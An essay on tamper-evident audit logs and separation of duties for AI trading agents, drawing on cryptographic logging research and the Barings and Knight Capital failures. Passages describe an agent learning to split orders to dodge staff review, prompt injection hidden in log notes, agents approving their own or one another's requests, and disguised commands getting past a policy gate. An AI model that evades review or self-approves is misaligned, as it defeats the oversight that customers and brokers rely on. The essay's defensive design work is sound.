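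These proofs do not stop a platform from maintaining two logs. It could show the customer a log with "sell 10" and the regulator one with "sell 100", and each would pass its own checks. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* explains that the platform would then have to keep the two versions separate indefinitely. The customer and the regulator can expose the deception by comparing roots, and if the platform signed both, it can't easily deny having issued them.

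Crosby and Wallach assume that the company keeping the log may be dishonest, and their design needs at least one honest auditor to make these comparisons. It also matters that the company can't predict which entries will go unchecked. For example, a broker could print the latest root on every trade confirmation. Few customers would ever use it, but the broker could not know which ones had kept a copy.

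Flight Recorder combines the chain and the tree. It builds a tree for every 100 events, hashes the root together with the value it anchored for the previous 100, and anchors only the combined hash. If someone deletes a whole batch of 100 events, the next anchored value no longer matches the log.

### What the tests detected

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two events. They edited entries, deleted entries and swapped neighbouring entries. They also created a second version of the log that branched off from the original. The table shows how often each level of protection revealed the tampering.

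| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and trees | Chain, trees and anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapped entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

No configuration raised a false alarm. The hash chain detected changes at nine of ten positions but missed a change to the final event. Flight Recorder stores each entry's hash in the next entry, so the chain doesn't protect the last entry until another one arrives. In the test, the tree detected the change to the final event because it had already stored a hash of every event in the batch.

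However, the test log's 10,000 events divide exactly into batches of 100, so the final event was in a finished tree. In a running log, up to 99 of the newest events may not yet be in a finished tree.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to the threat of a dishonest administrator. In the edit, delete and swap tests, the attacker altered entries without rebuilding the hashes around them. An administrator who wanted to hide a trade would rebuild all the hashes, producing a second version of the log. The chain and the trees never detected this second version without an anchor.

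The protection added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event to a plain log, which took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes. The reported overhead of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes is the total for the full system. The added time is far less than an order needs to travel over the internet. Around one event in 100 took 30 milliseconds because the software had to finish a tree and sign the anchor. A production system could do that work in the background.

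When the timing test was repeated on 38 real actions by SWE-agent, a coding agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds. This supports the conclusion that the delay is small, although 38 actions are too few to draw strong conclusions about a busy platform.

### Keys that change over time

A log can also use a secret key to make its chain harder to rebuild. The software adds a message authentication code, calculated with the key, to each entry. An intruder who can edit the log but doesn't have the key can't produce valid codes for the changed entries.

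This fails if the key is stored beside the log. One example is ibkr-agent, a gateway that connects AI agents to Interactive Brokers accounts. According to ibkr-agent's *Audit Log*, the program writes its log to a local database file and protects it with a keyed chain. The command that checks the log takes the key from the program's active configuration. Anyone who can read that configuration and write to the file could change an order in the log, recalculate all the later codes, and pass the check.

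An agent running on the same computer with the user's file permissions may be able to do both. The program also gives agents with the right permission a tool for reading recent log entries. This helps when a customer asks the agent what it did yesterday, but it also lets the agent see what the log captures.

Forward security limits the damage from a stolen key by replacing the key after every entry. Bellare and Yee defined this kind of protection for audit logs in the 1990s. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, combined a similar method with a hash chain. Their system works as follows:

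1. The logging computer and a trusted computer elsewhere share a starting key, A(0).
2. The logging computer uses the current key, A(j), to calculate the code for entry j.
3. It hashes that key to produce the next one: A(j+1) = H(A(j)).
4. It permanently erases the old key.

If an intruder takes over the computer after the fifth order, the only key on it is the one for the sixth entry. To change "sell 10" to "sell 100" in the third order without being detected, the intruder would need the third key, which can't be calculated from the sixth because the hash function can't be reversed. The trusted computer still has the starting key, so it can calculate every later key and check each code.

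Forward security therefore protects entries that no anchor covers yet. In the earlier example, the intruder who arrived at 10:09 could rewrite everything since 10:00, but with changing keys they could not forge a valid replacement for an order from 10:05. This protection depends on the computer erasing the old keys, including any copies in backups. Flight Recorder's chain has no changing keys and relies on its anchors instead.

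Ma and Tsudik (2008), in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, found a weakness in how Schneier and Kelsey's system checks a log. An auditor can check a log by sending the trusted computer only the final hash and its code. An intruder with the current key can change older entries, rebuild the hashes and produce a valid final code. The older codes would be wrong, but nobody would notice until the trusted computer checked every entry.

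### Deleting the newest entries

Keys that change do not stop an intruder from deleting entries. If the intruder removes orders 4 and 5 from the example, the log ends at order 3 with the correct hash, 950. The remaining entries are all genuine and their codes are all valid, so the log looks exactly like one that stopped earlier.

Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack and consider it realistic, because an intruder has good reason to delete the entries from just before the break-in. In an agent's trading log, those entries might show the prompt injection or stolen token that gave the intruder access.

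An auditor can detect the deletion if an anchor covers the missing entries. For example, an auditor who holds the value 800 for five orders will see that a log of three orders is too short. Orders logged since the last anchor can still be deleted without detection. Schneier and Kelsey's system writes a closing entry at the end of each log, so a finished log without one is suspicious. This check doesn't work on a log that is still running, because it has no closing entry yet.

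Ma and Tsudik solve this by combining all the entries' signatures into one and erasing the separate signatures. If an intruder removes the last two orders, the combined signature no longer matches, and the intruder cannot calculate the correct one for the first three. The intruder can still discard the whole log and start another, so a trusted party needs to know when the log began. Checking a single order is also slower, because the combined signature covers the entire log.

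The simplest defence is to copy each entry to another machine as soon as it is written. Schneier and Kelsey say that a computer with a reliable, constant connection to a trusted machine should just send its entries there, and that their system is for computers without such a connection. Brokers' data centres normally have one. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that detecting this kind of deletion after a break-in requires a copy of the log outside the compromised machine.

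### Write-once storage

Hash chains, trees and changing keys can reveal a deletion but can't prevent it. Schneier and Kelsey explain that prevention takes hardware that cannot erase what it has written, such as a write-once disc or a printer. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who wrote about tracking an intruder through computer networks in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder who deleted files over the network could not remove the paper record.

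An anchor shows only that something has changed, while write-once storage also keeps the original entry. Having the original is useful to brokers, who are legally required to produce the actual records.

How well write-once storage protects a log depends on how the manufacturer built it. Many products enforce the write-once rule through software on ordinary hard disks, and a person with full administrator rights and physical access to the disks may be able to get around that software. Even a true write-once disc doesn't prevent someone from writing a second disc with a false history and hiding the first.

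An outside party that holds the hash of the first disc can detect the substitution. The two methods work well together because write-once storage keeps the original and the anchor lets outsiders confirm that they are looking at it. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider hash chains and write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits.

### When a blockchain adds something

An anchor can be kept outside a blockchain. A timestamping service can sign the hash with the date and time, or an independent organisation can keep a public log of hashes. *NovaFabric* describes a system that uses a signed timestamp and a Merkle tree. In the five-order example, the auditor detects the false version by comparing 210 with 800, and the comparison is the same whether 800 came from a blockchain or an auditor's files.

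Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is the only option that doesn't require the parties to agree on a witness beforehand. A timestamping service requires both sides to trust the company that runs it, whereas anyone can look up the hash on a public blockchain, and the record survives if the operator of the log goes out of business.

They drew this conclusion from their analysis of the alternatives. They also report that only the version of Flight Recorder with blockchain anchors allowed a neutral third party to settle a simulated dispute, but they did not test any other kind of outside witness, such as a timestamping service, which might have worked as well.

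A blockchain probably adds little in a dispute between a customer and her broker, because their contract could name an independent timestamping service. If the customer worries that a service paid by the broker might help backdate a record, the broker could send each hash to two unrelated services, so that backdating would require both to cooperate.

A blockchain is more useful when the parties have no existing relationship. For example, one company's agent might delegate a task to a foreign company's agent, which then places a harmful order. If the companies had never agreed on a witness, both could still check a public record made before the dispute.

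Even then, they need to know which blockchain account belongs to the log, because an operator could otherwise publish two versions from two accounts and later choose the more convenient one. Flight Recorder requires the operator to announce its account in advance, and if that account publishes two anchors for the same batch, only the earlier one counts. The blockchain contains only hashes, so if the operator loses or withholds the orders, the public record still proves that a log existed but can't be used to find out what was in it.

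### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

An append-only log seems to conflict with a customer's request to delete her personal data. If the log's hash chain includes her name and messages directly, deleting them changes the hashes, and the log looks as though someone has tampered with it.

Flight Recorder avoids this by keeping the full details in a separate, encrypted store. The log itself holds a short record with the time, the tool and a hash of the details. The operator can delete the details and leave the hash in place. The chain and trees remain valid because the software calculated them from the short records.

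Similarly, the system described in *aiAuthZ* clears the encrypted details from old rows after the retention period but keeps the rows. It marks them as redacted and adds an entry about the redaction to the chain. An auditor can still verify that the system allowed or refused a request on a certain date, though the details of the request are gone. Crosby and Wallach's tree instead lets the company remove old entries completely and prove that it removed only those that the agreed rules allowed.

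Deleting an encryption key can have the same effect as deleting the data, since nobody can read the encrypted copy without it. This is useful when many backups contain copies. In Flight Recorder, each event has its own key, so the operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. The software derives each event's key from a batch key, which it derives from a master secret. Destroying only the event's key doesn't make the data permanently unreadable, because the operator can calculate the key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues say the operator must destroy or replace the batch key. But by their formula, anyone with the master secret could recreate the old batch key, so the operator must destroy that secret too.

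The remaining hash can also reveal the deleted text if it was as short as "sell 10 ROAR", because someone could hash every plausible order and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing it prevents this, as long as the operator deletes the number along with the text. The short record may also identify the customer through the time of an order or the tool she used. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that their method satisfies European data protection law, and say that compliance depends partly on whether someone can link the remaining data to a person.

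### An unchanged entry can be false

A valid hash chain with an outside anchor proves that the entries have not changed since the operator anchored them, but not that they were true. In a mailing-list message that Travis H. (2006) quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote*, Kelsey warned that such logs are reliable only if the computer records events accurately. Flight Recorder has the same limit. An attacker who takes over its machine can write false entries, and the software will hash and anchor them as usual.

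Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which a firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent's log for one email contains a confirmation under an employee's name. The log has a hash chain and signatures, and it could pass every integrity check because nobody had altered the entry. The auditor finds the problem only by looking at the records of the separate server that issues approvals, which has no approval for that email.

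Zhao also notes that auditors ask whether recorded events really happened and whether the records include every event. A hash chain cannot establish either. For example, an order that was never logged does not break the chain.

A bug can also put false entries in the log. Suppose a fault in a platform's logging code drops the final zero from each quantity. The agent sends an order to sell 100 shares, the market executes it, and the platform logs "sell 10". The platform anchors the hash a few minutes later. Any auditor who then checks the third entry will find that the hashes match, although the agent never sent an order to sell 10 shares.

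## Barings Bank, 1995: why the trader must not control the records

A hash chain protects a false entry just as well as a true one, so a log's reliability also depends on who writes it. At Barings, a London merchant bank, Nick Leeson placed trades in Singapore and also ran the office that recorded them. He hid his losses for more than two years. The bank collapsed on 26 February 1995, after his unauthorised trades lost £827 million.

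That figure comes from the official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). The finance minister, Kenneth Clarke, summarised its findings in a statement to Parliament, recorded in Hansard (1995). Closing the remaining trades raised the total to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). A later court case against one of the auditors put the losses at £791 million, according to Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*. Even the lowest figure is more than twice the group's recorded capital of about £350 million.

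### How Leeson hid the losses

Barings authorised Leeson to buy Japanese futures on either the Singapore or the Osaka exchange and sell them on the other at the same time. The two positions were supposed to cancel each other out while earning a small price difference. Instead, he bet on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices and booked those trades in an account numbered 88888. He opened the account on 3 July 1992, according to Outlook India's *Lessons From Leeson*, which draws on the Singapore investigation.

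Trading firms normally have a front office, which makes the trades, and a back office, which confirms them, records them and arranges payment. Leeson ran both, so he could make an unauthorised trade and then change its details in the books. The court case and a confidential report for the bank's administrators, which Gleeson (1995), in *How Leeson's deceit went unchecked for months*, described in the press, show how he did it:

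- In September 1992 he arranged a payment from another Barings company to cover the account's deficit. The money arrived on 1 October, but he recorded it as received on 30 September, the reporting date.
- In most months from February 1993 he arranged false entries that brought the account's balance to zero at the end of the month. He reversed them the next day.
- He told staff to shred the office copy of the account's statements and hand him the customer's copy.
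- When auditors asked about a large sum that another firm supposedly owed, someone showed them a falsified confirmation.

The hidden loss grew from more than £20 million at the end of 1993 to more than £200 million at the end of 1994, yet the draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia thought Barings might have survived if its managers had discovered the loss at that point.

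The court was less critical of the combined role than the inquiry was. It found that small brokers in Singapore usually put one person in charge of both offices, and that this added very little to the risk of unauthorised trading. But it also found that the auditor's procedures would have caught unauthorised trading unless someone fraudulently brought the balances to zero. Leeson could do that because he controlled the books, so his second role made the losses much harder to find, even if it did not make him more likely to break the rules.

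### The records that nobody compared

Some records were outside Leeson's control. The exchange knew Barings' positions because it required a deposit, called margin, to cover possible losses on them. Barings' London office knew how much money it sent to Singapore for these deposits, and it received data on clients' positions that it used to calculate how much margin those clients needed.

The money sent to Leeson's office did not match the money required. His office asked for round sums at the end of each trading day, and London assumed that the excess was for another Barings business. Gleeson quotes the administrators' report as finding "no complete reconciliation" of the two. The unexplained amount grew from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £306 million on 24 February 1995.

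London also had more detailed information. Barings' securities company electronically received details of margin calls on all of the Singapore office's trades every day, according to WatersTechnology's *Report Reveals Baring's Contac System Delivered Details Of Leeson's Trades*. Leeson had kept account 88888 out of the trading reports for London but had not blocked this second source. Clarke told Parliament that London had some information on the account and never analysed it.

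An auditor could have found the problem by comparing two totals on the 1993 balance sheet. The exchange required Barings to collect more margin from its customers than it passed on to the exchange. If customers had deposited £100 million, for example, the exchange might have held £80 million. The balance sheet instead showed more money at the exchange than customers had deposited, which meant some of the positions belonged to Barings itself. The court found the auditor, Deloitte & Touche in Singapore, negligent for failing to investigate.

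On 5 January 1995 the exchange asked Barings' Singapore office about a $100 million difference in the margin for account 88888, and on 11 January it wrote to the regional chief operating officer, The Independent reported. Barings' London office kept sending money to Singapore, a total of $921 million between the beginning of January and 24 February, exchange officials told the Los Angeles Times (1995).

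The inquiry blamed confusion among managers. Nobody at Barings accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities during 1994, and the bank welcomed his reported profits. At one point, managers acknowledged that his supposedly low-risk trading produced over 60% of the revenue from the bank's worldwide derivatives business. Internal auditors recommended in August 1994 that he stop running the back office, but Barings did not act. When managers finally ordered a reconciliation of the client loan accounts, they gave the job to the regional operations director and Leeson himself.

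Singapore's inspectors concluded that one Barings executive "clearly had an interest in concealing" the losses, according to The Independent. The British inquiry could not resolve every question, because it lacked access to some documents in Singapore and Leeson declined to co-operate. Whether the cause was confusion or concealment, the people who received the warnings did not act on them, so independent records were not enough.

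### Separation of duties for an AI agent

Separation of duties means that no one person controls every stage of a sensitive transaction. The principle comes from accounting and is also control AC-5 in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under AC-5, an organisation identifies the duties it needs to separate and sets people's system permissions accordingly.

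Control AU-9 in the same catalogue covers protecting audit records from unauthorised access, change and deletion. Its optional enhancements include storing the records on a separate physical system, using write-once media, limiting log management to a small group of administrators, and requiring two people to approve a deletion.

An agent connected to a retail broker starts with much less control than Leeson had, because the broker keeps its own books. But a customer can give the agent more control. A small company might let one agent trade, enter the trades in its accounting software and write the monthly report for the owner. The broker's log would still be accurate, but the owner might see only records that the agent had written.

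A platform can apply the principle by deciding separately who can write the log, who can change it and who can read it. One possible division is:

| Party | Add entries | Change or delete entries | Read entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | No | No | No, but it can see its orders and balances |
| Platform's order software | Yes, automatically | No | Only as needed to process orders |
| Log administrators | Corrections only, under their own names | Deletion after the retention period, with a second person's approval | Yes, with a record of each access |
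| Customer | No, but she can ask for a correction | No | Entries for her own account |
| Outside auditor | No | No | Yes |

If the agent explains its request, the platform can store the explanation in a field labeled as the agent's statement. An investigator can then see, for example, that the platform recorded a sale of 200 shares and that the agent described it as a sale of 20.

The administrators of the trading system should not also administer the log, because someone who controls both could repeat Leeson's method of changing an entry at the end of the month and changing it back the next day. A small broker where the same few engineers run both systems could pay an outside company to hold a copy of the log.

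### Whether the agent should read the log

Preventing the agent from reading the log matters most when the log shows how the platform checks orders. Suppose staff review every sale over $10,000 and the log marks those sales "sent for review". An agent that reads the log could learn to split a $12,000 sale into two sales of $6,000. It might do this without trying to deceive anyone, if the customer had told it to avoid delays and it found that smaller orders went through faster.

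The log can also carry a prompt injection. For example, if an attacker hid instructions in the notes field of an order, the log would store them even if the platform rejected the order. An agent that later looked up the reason for the rejection would read the instructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for any system that agents use.

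Privacy is a weaker reason for a complete ban. A platform's log covers many customers, so a faulty filter could show the agent someone else's trades. But brokers already have to separate customers' data in account statements, and could use the same access checks for the log.

An agent still needs some record of its past orders to trade safely. Suppose it sends an order for 50 shares and the connection fails before the reply arrives. If it sends the order again without checking, the customer may end up with 100 shares. The platform can prevent some duplicates by requiring a unique number on each order and rejecting repeats, but an agent that restarts and loses its memory may create a new number for the same purchase.

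Hiding the log from the agent also makes errors harder to correct. If a customer makes a sale on her phone and the log attributes it to the agent, the agent might notice the mistake before she does. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to contest what an agent did with their authority. Their argument supports showing the log to the customer, who has the money and the legal rights, but it doesn't require the platform to show it to the agent.

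A reasonable compromise is to let the agent see its orders and balances but not the audit log, much as Robinhood's connection includes an order history. The agent can then look up the 50-share order before trying again. If the history contains only fixed fields, such as the security, quantity, time and status, an attacker has little room to insert text.

The compromise doesn't hide every rule. If the platform rejects orders above a limit, the agent can find the limit by sending orders of different sizes. Only the checks that staff or software run after a trade remain hidden, and even those become visible if the platform emails the customer about them and the agent can read her inbox. She may also paste part of the log into the AI application and ask what it means, so her view of the log should leave out how the platform selects orders for review.

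### When the log fails

A log can be incomplete even if the agent has no access to it. The platform also has to decide whether to write each entry before or after it carries out the order.

If the software records first, it saves the request, waits for the storage system to confirm, and only then sends the order to the market. If it can't save the request, it refuses the order. It adds another entry when the result comes back. If it crashes between saving the request and recording the result, the log has a request with no result, so staff know which order to look up at the exchange.

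Executing an order before logging it gets the order to market sooner and lets trading continue if logging fails. But a crash between the two steps leaves a trade with no log entry, and an attacker who can disable the log could also make unlogged trades. Logging first removes that opportunity, although the same attacker could then stop the agent from trading by disabling the log.

Recording first costs the most when the agent is trying to limit a loss. Suppose a customer holds 200 shares and has told her agent to sell if the price falls to $48. The price reaches $48 while the log is unavailable, so the platform refuses the sale. Twenty minutes later the log is working again, and the agent sells at $43. The refusal has cost her $1,000, and her only benefit is a complete record of the trade.

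The platform could make an exception for protective orders, but its software can't easily recognise them. Someone who owns shares reduces risk by selling, while someone who has sold borrowed shares reduces it by buying. Selling one half of an option spread may look cautious but greatly increase the possible loss. Cancelling an order is usually safer than placing one, but not if the order was there to limit losses.

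A second log on separate equipment is a better solution. If the first log fails, the platform records the order in the second and executes it. If both fail, it refuses the agent's orders, alerts the customer and lets her trade through her own login, so that a control meant for her agent doesn't block her access to her money. Her own login is less useful if she is asleep, so the platform should tell customers about the rule before they rely on an agent to limit losses overnight.

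### A 2026 test of separated roles

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a system that applies the principle to agents with permission to run commands on a Windows computer. LLM stands for large language model. The system has four roles:

1. A planner drafts the action.
2. A policy gate, which is ordinary software with 17 rules, allows it, refuses it or asks for a person's approval.
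3. An executor checks the approval and runs the action.
4. An auditor reviews the log on a schedule.

The log, the rules and the gate are stored where the agent cannot write. Each approval covers one exact command or file and works once. Without that restriction, an agent could get approval for a harmless file and replace its contents before the executor ran it. Rechecking the file just before running it raised the block rate for this general kind of attack from 61.3% to 90.3%.

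Jing tested eight versions of the system on 313 cases, including normal work, dangerous commands, disguised commands and deliberate faults. The main measure was the success rate of 117 disguised commands that could run. With no controls, 98.3% succeeded. The four roles reduced this to 30.8%, and adding an operating-system sandbox, which restricts the files a program can reach, reduced it to 7.7%. Much of the protection therefore came from the sandbox, which would also work without the separated roles.

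The 7.7% figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable test and five of those (7.6%) took effect. The rates are almost the same, but the simulation had not predicted that any of those five would take effect, so it is a poor guide to which attacks will succeed.

Jing also gave three current models written instructions to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Between 89.8% and 100% of disguised commands succeeded under the study's main measure, which counts a request for approval as a success for the attacker because it assumes the agent will approve its own request. The instructions would probably have worked better if a person had made the decision. The comparison still supports separating approval from the agent, because a request for permission offers no protection when the agent can grant it.

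The separation made the system less useful. The full system blocked six of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). The gate had approved all six, but the sandbox allowed access to fewer folders than the gate did. A broker could make a similar mistake if its agent connection accepted orders for a security that its order system barred the account from trading.

The results for the log matter most for a trading platform. When one program wrote to it at a time, the log was complete. When several wrote at once, entries disappeared:

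| Programs writing at once | Entries lost before the fix | Entries lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

The programs interfered with one another's entries without any attacker being involved, and the system did not report the loss. Jing fixed the fault by making each program wait its turn and confirm that its entry had reached the disk, which made each write take about 4.5 times as long. A broker with thousands of connected agents would receive many requests at once, so testing one order at a time would miss this kind of fault. A hash chain might not reveal the missing entries either.

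Searching the log also became slower as it grew. At 50,000 lines, the system took 164 milliseconds to find a recent approval and 676 milliseconds to find the oldest one. Reading the file from the end cut the time for a recent approval to less than a millisecond, but finding the oldest still took 228 milliseconds. Jing estimates that a system handling a few hundred actions a day would reach 50,000 lines in a month or two. Trading platforms would need an indexed database, which most already have for their orders.

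In tests with deliberate faults, such as an unwritable log or a missing rules file, the system refused to act 87.5% of the time. That figure combines several kinds of fault, so it doesn't measure how reliably the system stops when only the log fails. The result still shows that code that enforces a rule against unrecorded actions needs testing as much as any other software.

An accident during the study shows why the log should be on a separate machine. With the sandbox turned off for a comparison, two test commands reached the live copy of the system through a network path and deleted a protected file. A monitoring check detected the deletion, and Jing restored the file. The gate, the log and the agent were all on one computer. A broker normally keeps its log on different machines from the customer's agent, but the same danger exists if the broker runs its own agents on the machines that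 hold its records.

Jing's paper is a preprint by a single author who tested one computer, and none of the tasks involved finance. Its attack rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would make a bad trade. The lost entries are more relevant, because any platform that lets several programs write to one file without coordination can lose entries in the same way.

### Comparing the log with outside records

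Even if the agent cannot control the log, the platform's staff still can. An administrator can leave out an entry or change the software that writes entries. Someone outside the platform therefore has to compare its log with records that its staff do not control.

For trades that took place, the best check is to compare the platform's log with the records of the exchange and the clearing house, which settles trades between brokers. If the platform's log is missing a sale of 20 shares, its total will differ from theirs by 20. This comparison can't reveal a missing entry for an order that the platform rejected, because that order never reached the exchange. The AI application's record of the request might reveal the missing entry, if the customer or the AI company has kept a copy that the agent couldn't edit.

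At Barings, Leeson lowered the exchange's margin calculation by offsetting one client's position against another's, so an auditor should compare individual trades as well as totals. An agent that sells 100 shares at $50 and buys them back at $53 ends the day with the same holding but $300 less cash, so a check of the holding alone would miss both trades. Leeson also prepared his accounts for the end of each month. Checks on unannounced dates would be harder to prepare for.

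The trader should not be the person who reconciles the records, and an agent should not be the only one to check its own trades. A customer can give a second program permission to read the broker's records but not to trade. If both programs use the same language model, they may misread an order in the same way, so a simple script is better for checking quantities and prices. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing, agents can also approve their own requests by sending them through one another.

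Someone must also be responsible for acting on a mismatch. The Independent reported that Barings' treasurer was worried enough about the unreconciled money to visit Singapore on 6 February 1995, and that the head of the Singapore office had by then accepted that Leeson should give up settlements. Officials there did not link the missing money to account 88888 until 24 February, according to the National Library Board's *Collapse of Barings*. Most of that year's losses came in the last two weeks of February. A platform could avoid such a delay by suspending the agent's permission to trade when a mismatch exceeds a set amount, and restoring it only after someone outside the trading team has explained the mismatch.

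## Knight Capital, 2012: losses faster than anyone reads the record

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, sent millions of unwanted orders to the market. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, whereas managers at Barings had more than two years to compare the records that would have exposed Leeson.

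The details of that morning come from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

### The eighth server

Knight sent orders to exchanges through a program called SMARS, which split each customer's order (the parent order) into smaller child orders. For a parent order of 1,000 shares, it might send ten child orders of 100 shares each. It was supposed to stop once it had bought all 1,000.

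The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new programme for retail orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code for it. This code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The fault developed in three steps:

1. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that counted how many shares of a parent order had already traded. Power Peg relied on that count to stop sending child orders, but Knight did not test it again after the move.
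2. In 2012 Knight reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. On a server with the new code, the setting started the new retail function. On a server with the old code, it still started Power Peg.
3. Knight began copying the new code to its eight servers in stages on 27 July, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

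On 1 August, seven servers handled the retail orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

The faulty code processed only 212 parent orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That averages nearly 19,000 trades per parent order and about 1,500 trades per second. The 4 million figure counts completed trades; the SEC gives the number of child orders only as "millions".

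When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It also had a short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 other stocks, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. Knight lost $460 million on these positions.

### The 97 emails

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. It had received other orders for the same retail programme from customers who wanted to trade before the opening. An internal system responded to these orders by sending a group of staff 97 automatic emails between about 8:01 and 9:30. The emails mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled".

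Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that monitoring them or doing a simple double-check of the servers could have prevented the losses.

That conclusion is easier to reach in hindsight. "Power Peg disabled" could have sounded reassuring, since Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier. To recognize the warning, a reader would have needed to know that the old code should no longer have been on any server. Still, the first email arrived 89 minutes before the opening, so there was time to ask about it. Staff did not use the emails to diagnose the problem after the opening either.

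### Noticing, understanding, deciding and stopping

Even when a log records 4 million bad trades, someone still has to notice the problem, understand it well enough to act, decide what to do and stop the orders.

At the opening, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in the 33 Account, which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Their main risk monitor, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened. It produced no automatic alerts and did not display the account's $2 million limit, so the person watching had to know the limit already. In heavy trading it also fell behind and gave inaccurate figures.

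Knight's staff could not quickly tell where the new positions were coming from because the 33 Account held positions from several sources.

Knight had no procedure to guide staff in such an incident. It relied mainly on its technology team, which tried to find and fix the fault while the system kept trading. The SEC said the team needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

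One attempt to stop the orders made things worse. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but the old Power Peg code was still on them, so they began making the same error as the eighth.

Senior staff saw the positions at the opening, so they knew something was wrong for most of the 45 minutes. A faster alert at 9:30 might therefore have saved little without a faster way to stop SMARS. Staff could have disconnected it first and looked for the fault afterwards. This would have interrupted genuine customer orders, because SMARS handled about 1% of all US share trading, but a few minutes of delay would probably have cost much less than the fault did.

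### What each minute cost

The size of a loss like this depends on how fast the money is going and how long it takes people to respond:

loss ≈ rate of loss × (time to notice + time to stop)

The time needed to stop includes understanding the problem and deciding what to do. Knight lost $460 million in about 45 minutes, an average of roughly $10 million a minute. The table shows how stopping earlier would have changed the loss, both at that rate and if the loss had accelerated.

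| Orders stop after | Loss at the average rate | Loss if it grew with the square of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $6 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | $460 million |

The average is only a rough guide because Knight's own trades moved prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Later purchases therefore tended to cost more than earlier ones. If Knight had bought at a steady pace, with each purchase raising the price by the same amount, and the price had later returned to its starting point, the loss would have grown with the square of the time Knight spent buying.

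Losses may have grown even faster than this, because the failed repair on the seven servers added more faulty orders partway through. Stopping the orders did not determine the final loss, which still depended on the prices at which Knight could close billions of dollars of unwanted positions.

A session lasting several hours would not have contained this loss. SMARS was Knight's own software and had no customer login to expire, but if it had needed a new authorisation four hours after the market opened, that would have been at 1:30 in the afternoon, more than three hours after the faulty trading ended. A one-hour session would have expired about 15 minutes too late. An inactivity timeout would not have ended the session either, because the program kept sending orders.

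At the average rate of loss, the session would have had to end after five minutes to keep the total near $50 million. Someone would also have had to look at the trades before renewing the session, because automatic renewal would have let the fault continue.

### Checks before an order reaches the market

Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, addresses this problem by requiring controls that act before a trade happens. The SEC adopted it in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. It covers trades a broker makes with its own money and trades customers direct through the broker's access.

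As the SEC describes it, a broker needs controls reasonably designed to:

- block orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- block erroneous orders, including duplicates and orders that exceed set prices or sizes, either individually or over a short period
- ensure that the broker complies with the regulations that apply to its orders.

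The broker must keep a written description of these controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the 33 Account, but nothing connected it to the software that sent orders. By the end, Knight's unwanted long and short positions totalled about $6.65 billion. At the average pace, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. A working limit could have stopped the orders almost immediately, though it might also have interrupted normal trading, because the account held positions from several sources.

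Knight had some automatic controls. One trading group had strategies that shut down when their losses passed a limit. SMARS capped the price of an order at 9.5% from the best price in the market, but the cap did not apply to opening-auction orders received before the market opened, which included all 212 parent orders.

The rule was in force but did not prevent the losses. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. In that review, the department mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, and it did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

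The rule also does little for a retail customer whose agent makes a small mistake, because it is meant to protect the broker, other traders and the financial system. The mistaken sale of 200 ROAR shares, for example, would probably pass every check, because the order is tiny by the broker's standards and the customer owns the shares.

### Turning a record into oversight

A log becomes useful during an incident when software checks each new entry against a rule. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. For a parent order of 1,000 shares, such a control would add up the shares in completed child orders and halt the program if the total passed 1,000. A working router should never exceed that number, so the rule would cause few false alarms.

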